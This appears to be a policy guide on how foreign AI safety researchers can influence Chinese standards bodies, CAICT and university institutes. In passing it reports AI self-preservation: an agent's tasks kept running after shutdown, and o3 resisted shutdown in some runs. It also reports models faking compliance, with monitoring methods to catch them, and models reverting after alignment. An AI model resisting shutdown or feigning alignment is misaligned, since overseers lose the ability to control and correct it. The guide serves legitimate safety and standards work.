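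TC260 published the second version with CNCERT, according to Sheehan. The framework's list of risks guides new standards. For example, the agenda of WG9's first meeting included standards on agents, human-like companions, AI-written code, training data and services for minors. The standard on human-like companions is a second mandatory standard. Its drafters developed it in parallel with the CAC's rule on the same subject and now have to revise it to match the final rule. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved in April 2027.

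A risk can appear in the framework and still have no standard. Version 2.0 covers biological and chemical misuse, but none of the titles on that first agenda mentioned it. The framework also includes loss of control, which the standards have so far addressed mainly through permissions, logs and shutdown for agents.

The lack of a published test for dangerous knowledge may mean that TC260 has no good test, in which case a workable method from a foreign researcher would be welcome. It may also mean that officials prefer not to publish such tests, or have given the work to another body. Emailing a drafter to ask whether a standard is planned takes little time and could save months of work on the wrong document.

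The framework has no guaranteed comment period, because the procedure for national standards does not apply to it. Outside ideas have to reach it through its compilers, the experts they consult or published work. Researchers in Japan and South Korea may have an additional route. In August 2025, a month before version 2.0 came out, Chinese delegates presented a paper on an AI safety governance framework at a meeting of the three countries' telecommunications standards bodies in Beijing, according to CCSA (2026), the Chinese body that hosted it. It is unclear whether the paper was a version of the framework. The meeting was small enough for real discussion, with 21 participants and 11 papers. The Japanese body, the Telecommunication Technology Committee, was to host the next one.

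### How to comment on a draft

Written comments are the only formal way for someone abroad to take part in TC260's work. The length of the comment period depends on the type of document.

| Document | Recent comment period |
|---|---|
| Draft national standard from TC260 | 60 days |
| Draft practice guide from TC260 | About two weeks |
| Draft CAC regulation | About four weeks |

TC260 publishes its drafts on its website, and the CAC publishes draft regulations with an address for comments. Each notice has its own instructions, so comments on a CAC regulation go to the CAC, even if a TC260 draft covers the same subject. To comment within the two-week periods, a researcher needs a Chinese-speaking colleague and a prepared position, because translating a guide and getting a university's approval could easily take longer.

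A comment on a draft standard works best if it concerns a single clause. Chinese drafting groups normally collect comments in a table, clause by clause, and record what they did with each one, so a general essay on AI risk is hard to fit in. The comment should include the clause number, the proposed wording, the reason and a short piece of evidence. For the shutdown requirement, the evidence could be a published experiment in which an agent's tasks kept running on a second computer after the operator pressed stop. Under the proposed wording, testers would then check both machines.

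Foreign researchers can also try to influence China's mandatory standards through their own governments. World Trade Organization rules require governments to notify other members of draft technical regulations that could significantly affect trade and depart from international standards, and these can include China's mandatory standards. Foreign governments normally have 60 days to comment, and researchers can send their points to the national office that handles such notices. The government will be interested mainly in trade, so a safety point also has to be relevant to its exporters.

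Researchers can also submit comments through business groups. In August, USITO asked its members for views on seven TC260 drafts, including the AI maturity method. In *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security* (2026), it also told members about the July guide on agent interaction and a companion guide on AI browsers. A trade group has Chinese-speaking staff and knows the procedure, but it represents its members and may drop a proposal that would make their products more expensive. Chinese drafters may also treat the comments it does submit as lobbying by American industry. A comment under the researcher's own name is easier to judge on its merits, though nobody has to answer it publicly.

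The most common reason comments fail is probably that they arrive after the important choices have been made. By the time the agent standard opens for public comment, its drafters will have worked on it for a year or more, and a working group will have voted for the text. The drafters can still correct a test or close a loophole, but they are unlikely to replace the standard's whole approach because of an email from abroad. Public criticism from Chinese companies and scholars did change the 2023 generative AI rules, but a lone foreign researcher cannot count on that kind of support.

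### SC42 and the international standards bodies

China's other main AI standards committee is SAC/TC28/SC42, usually called SC42. It is the Chinese counterpart of the similarly numbered international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. SESEC's *Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 for AI* (2024) describes the Chinese committee's field as basic and technical standards, risk management, trustworthiness, governance and applications. CESI runs its secretariat too.

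In mid-2025 the Chinese committee had 27 working groups, 62 expert members and 602 member companies, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025). By December its portfolio had reached 136 national and 208 sector standards, according to a later SESEC report. Its main purpose is to help companies build and use AI across the economy. A standard on how a company should organize its risk management would suit SC42, whereas a test that the CAC might require before a product launch belongs with TC260.

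The two committees also answer to different parts of the government. Xiong Jijun of MIIT chairs SC42's parent committee, TC28, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026). TC28's vice-chairs include officials from the Central Military Commission's equipment department and the agency for the defence industry. A foreign university's research-security office may ask about these ties, although they do not make an AI terminology standard a military project.

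Researchers abroad can reach many of the same people through the international committee. They would first join the AI committee of their own country's standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain, which can then nominate them as experts. More than 100 experts from the Chinese SC42 are registered with the international committee, and they take part in all five of its working groups. Chinese convenors lead the groups on data and on computational approaches, though a safety researcher would more naturally choose the group on trustworthiness.

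China can then adopt an international standard as a national one, as it did in 2024 with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organizations should manage AI. But the process takes years, and requirements that many countries must agree on tend to be general. Even after adoption, the CAC can keep using TC260's own tests. The international route is therefore better for shared definitions and management procedures than for an urgent test of a dangerous capability.

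International standards work also gives China a way to spread its own standards. 南方都市报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026) reported in November that China was leading work on 78 international AI standards. TC260 set up a study group for this purpose in spring 2026, alongside WG9. Lin Ning of CESI chairs the group, and its tasks include comparing Chinese and foreign standards and promoting Chinese proposals. A foreign researcher who publishes a careful comparison of shutdown tests in different countries would be doing part of the group's work, and so has good reason to send it the result.

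Foreigners could reach drafters of the agent standard through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. China Mobile submitted a revised text on security when AI agents call on other services to an ITU study group on 25 August 2026, according to a document list from ITU (2026). Governments, companies and universities can join the ITU's standards work, so a foreign university could discuss that text in English with China Mobile's experts. The text is separate from the Chinese standard, but 人民邮电报 reports that China Mobile drew on its earlier ITU work when it prepared the Chinese project.

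ITU workshops take less commitment. At one in September 2026, Clement Neo, the founder of Neo Research, spoke about evaluating "overeagerness" in agents, their tendency to go further than they should. According to ITU's programme, Kai Wei of CAICT moderated the session and an Alibaba security manager also spoke. A 20-minute talk lets researchers present a test to people who work on Chinese standards without needing membership in China, though it does not get the test into a standard.

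### Where TC260 stands on the two ladders

A researcher's access to TC260 depends on their employer. An individual abroad can submit written comments. Some outsiders also attend meetings, as SESEC's observers did in Zhuhai, but SESEC has official European backing, and an unknown researcher should not expect the same treatment. An employee of a China-registered member can obtain formal membership, the highest level of access.

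TC260 ranks near the top for influence. Most of its AI work is on the fourth rung (drafting standards that companies follow), and its two mandatory projects are on the fifth (drafting binding text). The CAC can still overrule it, as the forced revision of the companion standard shows. No other body that accepts input from unknown foreign researchers is closer to rulemaking. That makes TC260 worth the effort of writing in Chinese and meeting short deadlines for a researcher with a specific, testable proposal, but one with a broader argument about where AI is heading would gain little from it.

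## Working with CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) advises the industry ministry, MIIT, drafts standards and tests AI models. Its staff are far easier for foreigners to meet than CAC officials are, but there appears to be no public example from 2025 or 2026 of a foreign safety researcher running a joint project with it. Foreign work has reached CAICT mainly through publication, because its staff read foreign safety research closely and reuse it.

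### What CAICT does for the government

CAICT began in 1957 as a telecommunications institute, and some people in the industry still use its old name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018). It now has branches across China. Its experts often publish articles that set out MIIT's view of a technology, and they contribute to policy and legislation.

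In its 2021 service catalogue, CAICT said it had played a leading role in supporting the drafting of 17 national documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013. Nine of the national documents came from the State Council and eight from the general offices of the Party and the State Council. CAICT's own count covers telecommunications and industrial policy as well as AI, and it doesn't show how much of any text CAICT wrote.

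CAICT's leadership of the 2019 committee on recommendation algorithms is firmer evidence, because the account of it comes from outside CAICT. CAICT is also leading an industry standard on how organizations should manage AI risks. Its report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) had authors from MIIT and the police ministry as well as from CAICT and its industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An idea in that report has therefore reached some officials, even if it never becomes policy.

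CAICT also sells testing, certification and consulting to companies. It is unclear how much of its income comes from these services and how much from the ministry.

### What its model tests measure

In its first round of safety tests, in early 2024, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight language models. The questions covered 12 categories, including gender bias, dangerous chemicals, personal information and "anti-human tendencies". CAICT gave each model two scores, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains. The responsibility score was the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counted refusals as passes, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility.

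One of the eight models was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Anyone could download it, so its inclusion doesn't mean that Meta took part.

By January 2026 the benchmark had more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, and more than 30 organizations had helped build it. Its main headings were data security, social ethics, and "bottom lines and red lines", which covers politically sensitive and illegal content. A few of the ethics questions test whether a model demands rights or expresses hostility towards people. These may reflect concern about loss of control, or CAICT may simply want to stop chatbots from unsettling their users. A 2025 revision added a "frontier" section.

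CAICT's tests of coding models are more informative about dangerous abilities. CAICT combined pieces of real open-source code with malicious instructions to make over 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". According to AI Safety in China, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. Those models are now old, so the figures are more useful for understanding CAICT's methods than for judging current risks.

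CAICT ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. In a November 2025 report, it gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. That report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, and the January report mentions chemical and biological weapons only in passing. A researcher with a test for AI-enabled hacking will therefore find more common ground with CAICT than one with a test for pathogen design.

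Companies sign themselves up for the tests. In the 2026 round, CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, issue certificates and publicize the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Eligible products included coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models.

### The AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT runs, published six voluntary safety promises. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. In July 2025 CAICT and other members of CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, issued an expanded version with a seventh promise.

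| Subject | What a company promises in the 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Risk management | To name a person responsible for safety, set up a team and define risk baselines |
| Model testing | To have testers attack each model before releasing or updating it |
| Data | To look for poisoned training data and restrict access to business data |
| Infrastructure | To test its systems for weaknesses and prepare an emergency response |
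| Transparency | To disclose what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries |
| Frontier research | To publish safety research and assess misuse in high-risk fields |
| International cooperation (new in 2025) | To share experience of managing risks and help spread AI skills |

The Carnegie Endowment found that the Chinese commitments closely resemble those AI developers from several countries made at the 2024 Seoul summit. But the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds set in advance. The Chinese version calls for baselines but doesn't specify what a company must do when a model exceeds one, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

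By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. In July 2025, 18 of them had published their own accounts of what they were doing, with 43 examples in all, such as how they organized their safety teams and attacked their own models. CAICT promised "test verification" as a next step when it announced the 2025 version, but six months later it still described checking the disclosures as future work. The disclosures are useful for comparing what companies say they do, but they are not evidence of compliance.

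Observers disagree about whether support has weakened. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) pointed out that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of commitments. A reader replied below the article that this "round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first version. The 2025 text partly supports the reader, since it names CnAISDA's members, not companies, as its initiators. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its mind. Elmgren and colleagues' more serious criticism was that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025.

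### Who belongs to the industry alliance

CAICT provides AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. In 2019 AIIA had more than 250 regular members, over 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, according to New America's *Translation*. The vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Tsinghua University. By 2021 the alliance had over 500 members, mostly large companies that did not specialize in AI.

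The members are organizations, so a researcher abroad can't expect to join as an individual. It is unclear whether foreign-invested companies qualify, so a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary should ask the secretariat before making plans that depend on membership.

Three of AIIA's working groups are relevant to safety. The policy and law group has discussed a scholars' draft AI law and held a seminar on the risks of artificial general intelligence. The safety governance group helped CAICT create the model tests. Engaging with the science and technology ethics group requires more care. When it began work in 2024, almost all of its guiding experts came from universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military, which a foreign university's research-security office will want to know before anyone accepts an invitation.

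Safety is a small part of the alliance's work. At its plenary in February 2026, the MIIT official Gan Xiaobin called manufacturing the main battlefield for AI, according to GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026). Gan listed four priorities, the last of which included safety tools and industry self-regulation.

### How foreigners have reached CAICT

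The clearest recent contact was at the ITU workshop of September 2026, where Wei Kai of CAICT moderated Clement Neo's session. Wei is also one of CnAISDA's leaders, so he is one of the more useful people at CAICT for a foreign researcher to know. ITU programmes are a good place to look for other CAICT staff who work in English.

CAICT staff also took part in the World Internet Conference's discussion of frontier risks in March 2026 and, according to Graylin and colleagues, in workshops at the World AI Conference in July. Yu Xiaohui spoke in March at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, and urged AI companies to make their models and agents more secure (GMT8 Press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026)). These were meetings and speeches, not joint projects.

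Foreign companies can also meet CAICT in industry groups. CAICT has a profile with the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which works on connected devices. An engineer there may be able to pass on a message, but the alliance doesn't deal with AI safety.

The best precedent for a joint report is from March 2024, when CAICT and Concordia AI collected examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. These included testing models, protecting their weights and adopting policies like Anthropic's, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The project brought ideas from foreign laboratories into CAICT's standards work through a Chinese intermediary, though it may not have led to the safety commitments that AIIA published nine months later.

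**Influence through publication.** CAICT's January 2026 report recommends three ways to catch a model that only pretends to follow the rules, all of which foreign groups had already proposed. The first, from Anthropic, Redwood Research and their academic partners, is to mislead the model about whether it is being trained, tested or used for real. The second, from Apollo Research, is to hide a test for dangerous abilities inside an ordinary task. The third, from OpenAI and LASR Labs, is to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The report also cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. However, the twelve organizations that CAICT thanks by name are all Chinese.

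A foreign researcher can therefore get a method into a CAICT report without meeting its authors. Publishing the method with code and a short Chinese summary makes this more likely.

The researcher in Munich who can check whether an agent's shutdown function works has a good subject to propose to CAICT, because CAICT's staff already know the Palisade result. CAICT began evaluating agents in 2024, but mostly for how well they planned, used tools and served users. The researcher could suggest adding a shutdown check and present it as a way to stop a faulty agent in a factory, which fits MIIT's responsibilities better than a warning about superintelligence.

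The proposal should arrive by January 2027, before CAICT decides on the next summer's tests. CAICT's January 2026 report lists phone and fax numbers and a website but no email address, so an introduction from Concordia AI or an ITU contact is more practical than a cold letter. A Chinese co-author could also ask about research funding, because the evaluation laboratory that CAICT houses for MIIT held an open call for projects in 2024.

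CAICT also runs a database of AI vulnerabilities that takes reports from security companies and independent hackers. A foreigner who finds a flaw in a Chinese model should tell its developer first, because otherwise a state body may learn of the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

### Where work with CAICT goes wrong

A friendly meeting with CAICT may not produce any results, because the staff who represent it abroad don't necessarily design its tests and can praise a proposal without having the authority to adopt it. It helps to end the meeting with a small request that someone can accept or refuse, such as the name of the engineer responsible for agent tests or a trial on one open model. If two follow-up messages get no answer, the researcher should try TC260's drafters instead.

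Joint testing is also difficult because CAICT keeps much of its method private. It publishes the categories, the number of questions and overall results, but seldom which model got which score. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that only CAICT's was updated regularly, though its public scores didn't name the companies. Keeping the questions secret makes them harder to train for, but it also prevents outsiders from reproducing the results. A foreign researcher could get around this by running a public test on the same open models and asking CAICT whether its own test ranks them in the same order.

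CAICT's commercial interests are harder to work around. It helps write standards, sells tests and certificates, and runs an alliance that many of its customers belong to. It therefore has a reason to prefer tests that companies can pass, and may not welcome a foreign method that fails most products, however good the method is. However, CAICT did report that most of the coding models it tested were at medium or high risk. It didn't name them, which may allow it to publish bad results without losing customers.

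### Where CAICT stands on the two ladders

CAICT's openness to foreigners extends as far as invited talks. Anyone can read its reports, and foreigners meet its staff at conferences and ITU workshops. There is no clear public precedent for visiting posts or joint papers with foreign safety researchers.

Its influence varies with the kind of work.

| Rung | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
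| Advice to ministries | The 2019 committee on algorithms, and MIIT's ownership | Firm, with support from Sheehan's interviews |
| Testing for regulators | CAICT named support for regulation as a purpose of its tests in 2024 | Weak, because companies volunteer and no rule is known to depend on the scores |
| Drafting standards | The certification scheme for algorithms and the industry standard on AI risk management | Firm, though the second is still a project |
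| Drafting binding text | CAICT's count of 129 national and ministry documents | Moderate for industrial policy, weak for AI rules |

CAICT is a strong choice for a proposal about AI in factories, telecommunications or software development. The CAC makes the rules for public chatbots and consumer agents, and TC260 is closer to the CAC than CAICT is.

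## Working with institutes at Tsinghua and Peking University

Tsinghua and Peking University are probably the easiest parts of China's advisory system for a foreign academic to work with, because many of their scholars speak English and publish with people abroad. The best first contact for a policy proposal is usually Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), whose dean, Xue Lan, advises the State Council. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University is a better choice for technical work on alignment. None of these institutes writes binding rules, so their value depends on which officials their scholars can reach.

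### How academic advice reaches leaders

Chinese leaders turned to scholars partly because they had trouble getting reliable information from their own system, according to *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022), which draws on interviews with six Party officials, nine scholars and three university administrators. Critics often accused ministries' research institutes of favouring their own ministries, and local governments kept news of problems from the centre. Academics had less reason to protect a ministry or local government, but they are not independent of the Party. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national goals.

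Sometimes officials make contact first, as the CAC did in 2019 when it asked for a technical committee on algorithms and deepfakes. In 2013 a ministry asked one of the scholars Zhao interviewed to turn a book she had written into a 3,000-word report. She was busy and told the officials to do it themselves, not realizing that they wanted a *neican*, an internal memo for leaders.

A memo of this kind, normally less than 6,000 words long, introduces a problem, proposes a solution and identifies who should act. The Party's General Office edits the memos it selects and circulates them to leaders in classified journals, so a scholar can bypass several layers of bureaucracy. A leader who wants something done writes an instruction, called a *pishi*, on the memo, and the departments concerned have to respond.

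Scholars have strong reasons to write memos. Some research organizations pay up to 100,000 yuan for a memo that prompts an instruction from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?*, which is based on the same interviews. That is most of an average academic's annual salary. Universities may also count such a memo as equal to an article in a leading international journal.

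Memos face heavy competition, though. Chinese universities submitted 8,878 memos and similar reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, on subjects from farming to foreign policy. Party committees at various levels adopted about half of them, but adoption doesn't guarantee a change in policy. The instructions are confidential, so outsiders can rarely trace what a memo achieved.

Foreign researchers can't submit these memos and shouldn't ask to see one. They can give a Chinese scholar a short published brief that covers the problem, the remedy and the agency that could carry it out. The scholar may well use the idea without crediting the source. Urgent, practical problems suit the memos best, so a recent incident involving an AI agent is more useful material than a general argument about superintelligence.

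Expert committees offer a more visible route. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) set up a national committee on AI governance in 2019, chaired by Xue. The committee published principles that year and ethical norms in 2021. Members can put ideas into an official document under their own names, although neither text binds companies.

Scholars also draft laws, sometimes at the government's request. In 2003 a State Council office commissioned Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to study a law on personal information. Zhou's team published a draft in 2006, and the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in 2021. A scholars' draft AI law from 2024 would require safety assessments of "critical AI", according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. A foreign researcher could help its drafters decide what the assessments should test, but the earlier case suggests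 that a law may take many years to pass.

### The Institute for AI International Governance

Tsinghua founded I-AIIG in April 2020. It does policy research, not technical work, so it can help explain why a test matters but probably can't help build one. The computer scientist Andrew Yao chairs its academic committee, and the former diplomat Fu Ying is its honorary president.

I-AIIG's government ties come mainly through Xue. Brookings lists him as a State Council counsellor, a post that lets him send proposals to senior leaders but gives him no vote on policy. Fudan University's biography *Xue Lan* (July 2026) still names him as head of the national AI governance committee. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment singled out I-AIIG and CAICT among the think tanks that contribute to AI rulemaking.

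The institute also has a link to standards work through Zhou Bowen, the chair of WG9, who is listed on I-AIIG's *Research Fellows* page. Another fellow is Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so Americans should check who else is involved in a joint project before sharing unpublished technology.

The best public evidence of Xue's influence is the phrase "agile governance." Xue told Kuo in *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 podcast interview, that rules for AI can't be comprehensive or fully accurate because the technology changes before a normal rulemaking process is finished. In Xue's view, regulators should move fast, use light measures, and work with companies rather than treat them as enemies.

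The World Economic Forum published a paper on agile governance in 2018. Xue's committee made agile governance one of its eight AI principles in June 2019, and the general offices of the Party and the State Council used the phrase in their guidelines on science ethics in March 2022. This sequence suggests that a Chinese scholar helped a foreign idea reach the leadership, though officials could have read the paper themselves. Agile governance is also a slogan, which is easier to adopt than a duty to test models.

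**Severe risks.** Xue has warned about these at home as well as abroad. In an interview with *People's Daily* in July 2026, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, he called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk, alongside misuse and effects on society. He also said that people must avoid a stage in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. He was the lead drafter of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good. (Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference described AI itself as a public good, which is a different claim.)

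Xue has concerns besides severe risk, and he sometimes puts them first. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) translates a speech, mostly about getting AI into wide use, that he gave at a conference on the digital economy. He mentioned safety as one of the things AI needs in order to spread, along with computing power, liability rules and public trust. An auditing method that makes hospitals more willing to buy an AI system would fit this argument well.

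I-AIIG is also working on international evaluation standards, ways to rate how mature a developer's safety work is, and cross-border cooperation, according to Triolo's contribution to Graylin and colleagues. These are good subjects for a first proposal.

I-AIIG held at least four events relevant to foreigners in July 2026. It and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a foreign non-profit, co-hosted an official side event at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva, which nearly 200 people attended, according to I-AIIG (2026). I-AIIG (2026) reported that more than 40 senior people from governments, companies and universities joined its private discussion of frontier AI two days later. Its forum at the World AI Conference drew over 300 people, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). I-AIIG says it also helped host a closed workshop at the conference on assessing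 frontier risks and recognizing safety standards across borders.

The Geneva side event is the best model for a foreign non-profit. The two organizations shared the work, and they presumably didn't have to file the event with Chinese police because they met outside mainland China. A newcomer would find a public forum easier to get into than the private meetings. I-AIIG's annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum was also held outside the mainland in 2023, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Staff from Anthropic and The Future Society, a Western non-profit, took part in its session on frontier AI.

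The United Nations University and Tsinghua opened a hub for ethical and responsible AI at I-AIIG in April 2026, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026). A researcher whose government is wary of Chinese universities may find it easier to get approval for a project under the UN's name, though Tsinghua still hosts the hub.

I-AIIG publishes a general email address. Writing to a specific researcher about one of their papers will probably work better than asking to meet Xue.

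### The Center for International Security and Strategy

Fu Ying founded the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in 2018. Da Wei, a specialist on the United States, directs it. The centre studies foreign policy and security, and AI governance is one of its four research areas. It shares staff with I-AIIG, including Xiao Qian, who has a senior post at both, so someone who knows Xiao doesn't need a separate introduction to the other institute.

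Fu was a vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, and later chaired the legislature's foreign affairs committee. These posts make her a credible channel to diplomats, but they are much weaker evidence that she influences the CAC's domestic rules.

Her interest in AI safety predates the recent summits. In 2019 she led the development of AI principles that included safety and controllability. In 2020 she and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, wrote an article for the magazine *Noema* on how their countries could reduce the risks of AI. CISS also runs the long-standing dialogue on AI and national security with Brookings.

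In a February 2025 article, Fu disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about the danger of releasing powerful models openly. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. She would therefore resist a proposal to restrict the release of model weights, but not a way to find flaws in open models.

CISS is a good choice for proposals about AI in nuclear command, attacks that one side might mistake for accidents, or incident reports between governments. It can offer a place in an expert discussion or a joint article. It is less useful to someone with a test for Chinese chatbots. Researchers from outside the United States should ask whether a planned meeting is open to other nationalities.

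### Andrew Yao's computer science institute and the College of AI

Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China. He leads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which is home to the elite undergraduate "Yao Class", and its newer College of AI. Graduates of the class have gone on to leading AI start-ups and research institutions, so Yao may influence how Chinese companies think about AI more by teaching than by advising officials.

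Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. The letter is good evidence of official respect for his scientific work, but it doesn't show that Xi agrees with him about AI risk.

Yao's warnings are unusually direct. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing. He and Xue also co-wrote, with Bengio and others, a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Yao helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose fifth meeting was in London in 2026.

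The College of AI describes its purpose as pioneering research and training top talent, so safety is one interest among many. But experts there met with a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Xu Wei of Yao's computer science institute may be easier to reach than Yao. Elmgren and colleagues list Xu among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's AI safety network.

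Foreign computer scientists have the most to gain from Yao's institute. They could propose a joint paper, give a seminar or ask a professor to host a student. A policy researcher would do better at I-AIIG and could still meet people from Yao's institute at the two institutes' joint workshops.

Tsinghua may soon have another safety group to approach. The university listed the launch of an AI safety hub, 清智人工智能安全枢纽, on 21 July 2026, together with an international symposium. Foreign researchers may want to ask which department runs it and whether it will host them.

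### Peking University

Peking University's public record of influence on AI safety policy is thinner than Tsinghua's. The university has important scientists, lawyers and foreign policy experts, but no AI governance scholar with posts as prominent as Xue's. The difference in actual influence may be smaller, because memos are secret and foreign writers have paid much more attention to Tsinghua.

Peking University's main AI institute, the Institute for AI, covers far more than safety. Zhu Songchun, who became its dean in 2020, is a member of China's national political advisory body. In 2023 he proposed that China give artificial general intelligence the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. Officials who hear from the institute may therefore hear more about speeding AI up than about making it safe.

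The institute's Yang Yaodong leads one of China's best-known alignment groups. In 2023 the group published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* with co-authors from Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI also co-wrote it, so Concordia is an obvious place to ask for an introduction. The group has also released BeaverTails, a public dataset that rates the helpfulness and harmfulness of answers separately.

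Its most relevant result for regulators is in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a best paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2025. The researchers trained models to behave in a certain way, then trained them further on a small amount of other data. The models tended to slip back towards their original behaviour, and larger models did so more strongly. The researchers argue that a model learns far more from its huge original dataset than from the small one used for alignment, so further training disturbs the alignment first. A safety test on the day of release may therefore be a poor guide to how an open model behaves after someone else modifies it.

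The researcher in Munich who can test whether an agent's shutdown function works could ask this group to repeat the test on two or three Chinese open models. A short technical note by April 2027 would be more useful than a full conference paper, because TC260 will probably publish its draft agent standard by mid-2027. The researchers could publish the note in Chinese and English and send it to the standard's drafters. BAAI is on the US Entity List, so they should also check whether any collaborator has a post there.

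Peking University has also had direct contact with the leadership on AI through Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 Politburo lecture and co-authored the alignment survey. According to Beijing Normal University, an AI safety and governance institute in Beijing, apparently Beijing-AISI, has invited Peking University researchers to join its work. This connects Peking University to the city government more than to the ministries.

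**Law and international relations.** Zhang Ping of the law school has headed the Institute for AI's centre for safety and governance, so she is a natural contact for a proposal that needs both lawyers and engineers. Her colleague Xue Jun helped draft the E-Commerce Law of 2018, which is good evidence that legislators consult the law school on technology, but not that they consult it on dangerous AI.

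Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, founded by the foreign policy scholar Wang Jisi, has studied technology competition with the United States. In January 2022 it published a report that covered AI and concluded that China would suffer more than America if the two countries cut their technological ties. The report disappeared from the institute's website within days. Foreigners who write with Chinese scholars should expect similar limits on conclusions that embarrass the government, and should agree beforehand on what to do if one side can't publish.

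Economists may have a better channel to the leadership than either group. Peking University's National School of Development was one of the original 25 national high-level think tanks, which Zhao says report directly to the Party's General Office. One of its professors, Shen Yan, has written about the risks of an AI investment bubble in the United States. A proposal about insurance, liability or the cost of AI accidents might suit the school, but there is no well-known case of the school sending AI safety advice to leaders.

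### Visiting posts and degree programmes

| Opening | Whom it suits | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman Scholars, Tsinghua | Graduates aged 18 to 28 | A funded one-year master's in global affairs, taught in English |
| Yenching Academy, Peking University | Recent graduates | A funded master's in China studies, taught in English |
| Postdoctoral post | People who have just finished a doctorate | Research under a professor, usually for about two years |
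| Visiting scholar | Established researchers | A stay of weeks or months, with a professor as host |

Xue is also dean of Schwarzman College, where about 80 percent of the students come from outside China. Its course is the simplest way for a young researcher to spend a year near Tsinghua's AI scholars. Admission doesn't guarantee work with I-AIIG, so applicants should contact a possible supervisor there once they have a place. Most foreign applicants have to apply by September to start the following August.

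I-AIIG has postdoctoral fellows and non-resident researchers, but its website has no section for visiting scholars. A visitor will normally need a professor to act as host and ask the university for approval. An email to that professor should give dates, a source of funding and one piece of work to finish together. Six months' notice is sensible.

A university affiliation also gives access to some campus events. Only students and staff of Tsinghua and Peking University could sign up for a talk in English at Schwarzman College by Fabrizio Hochschild-Drummond, a former UN official, according to the event page for *International AI Governance*. A visitor to one university may therefore be able to attend events at the other.

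### Whether officials follow these scholars or only foreigners do

Foreigners may overrate Xue, Fu and Yao because these three speak English and travel. Xue has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and a fellowship at Brookings. On 30 April 2026 he spoke about existential risk at an event on Capitol Hill led by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Few Chinese officials who write rules have done anything similar.

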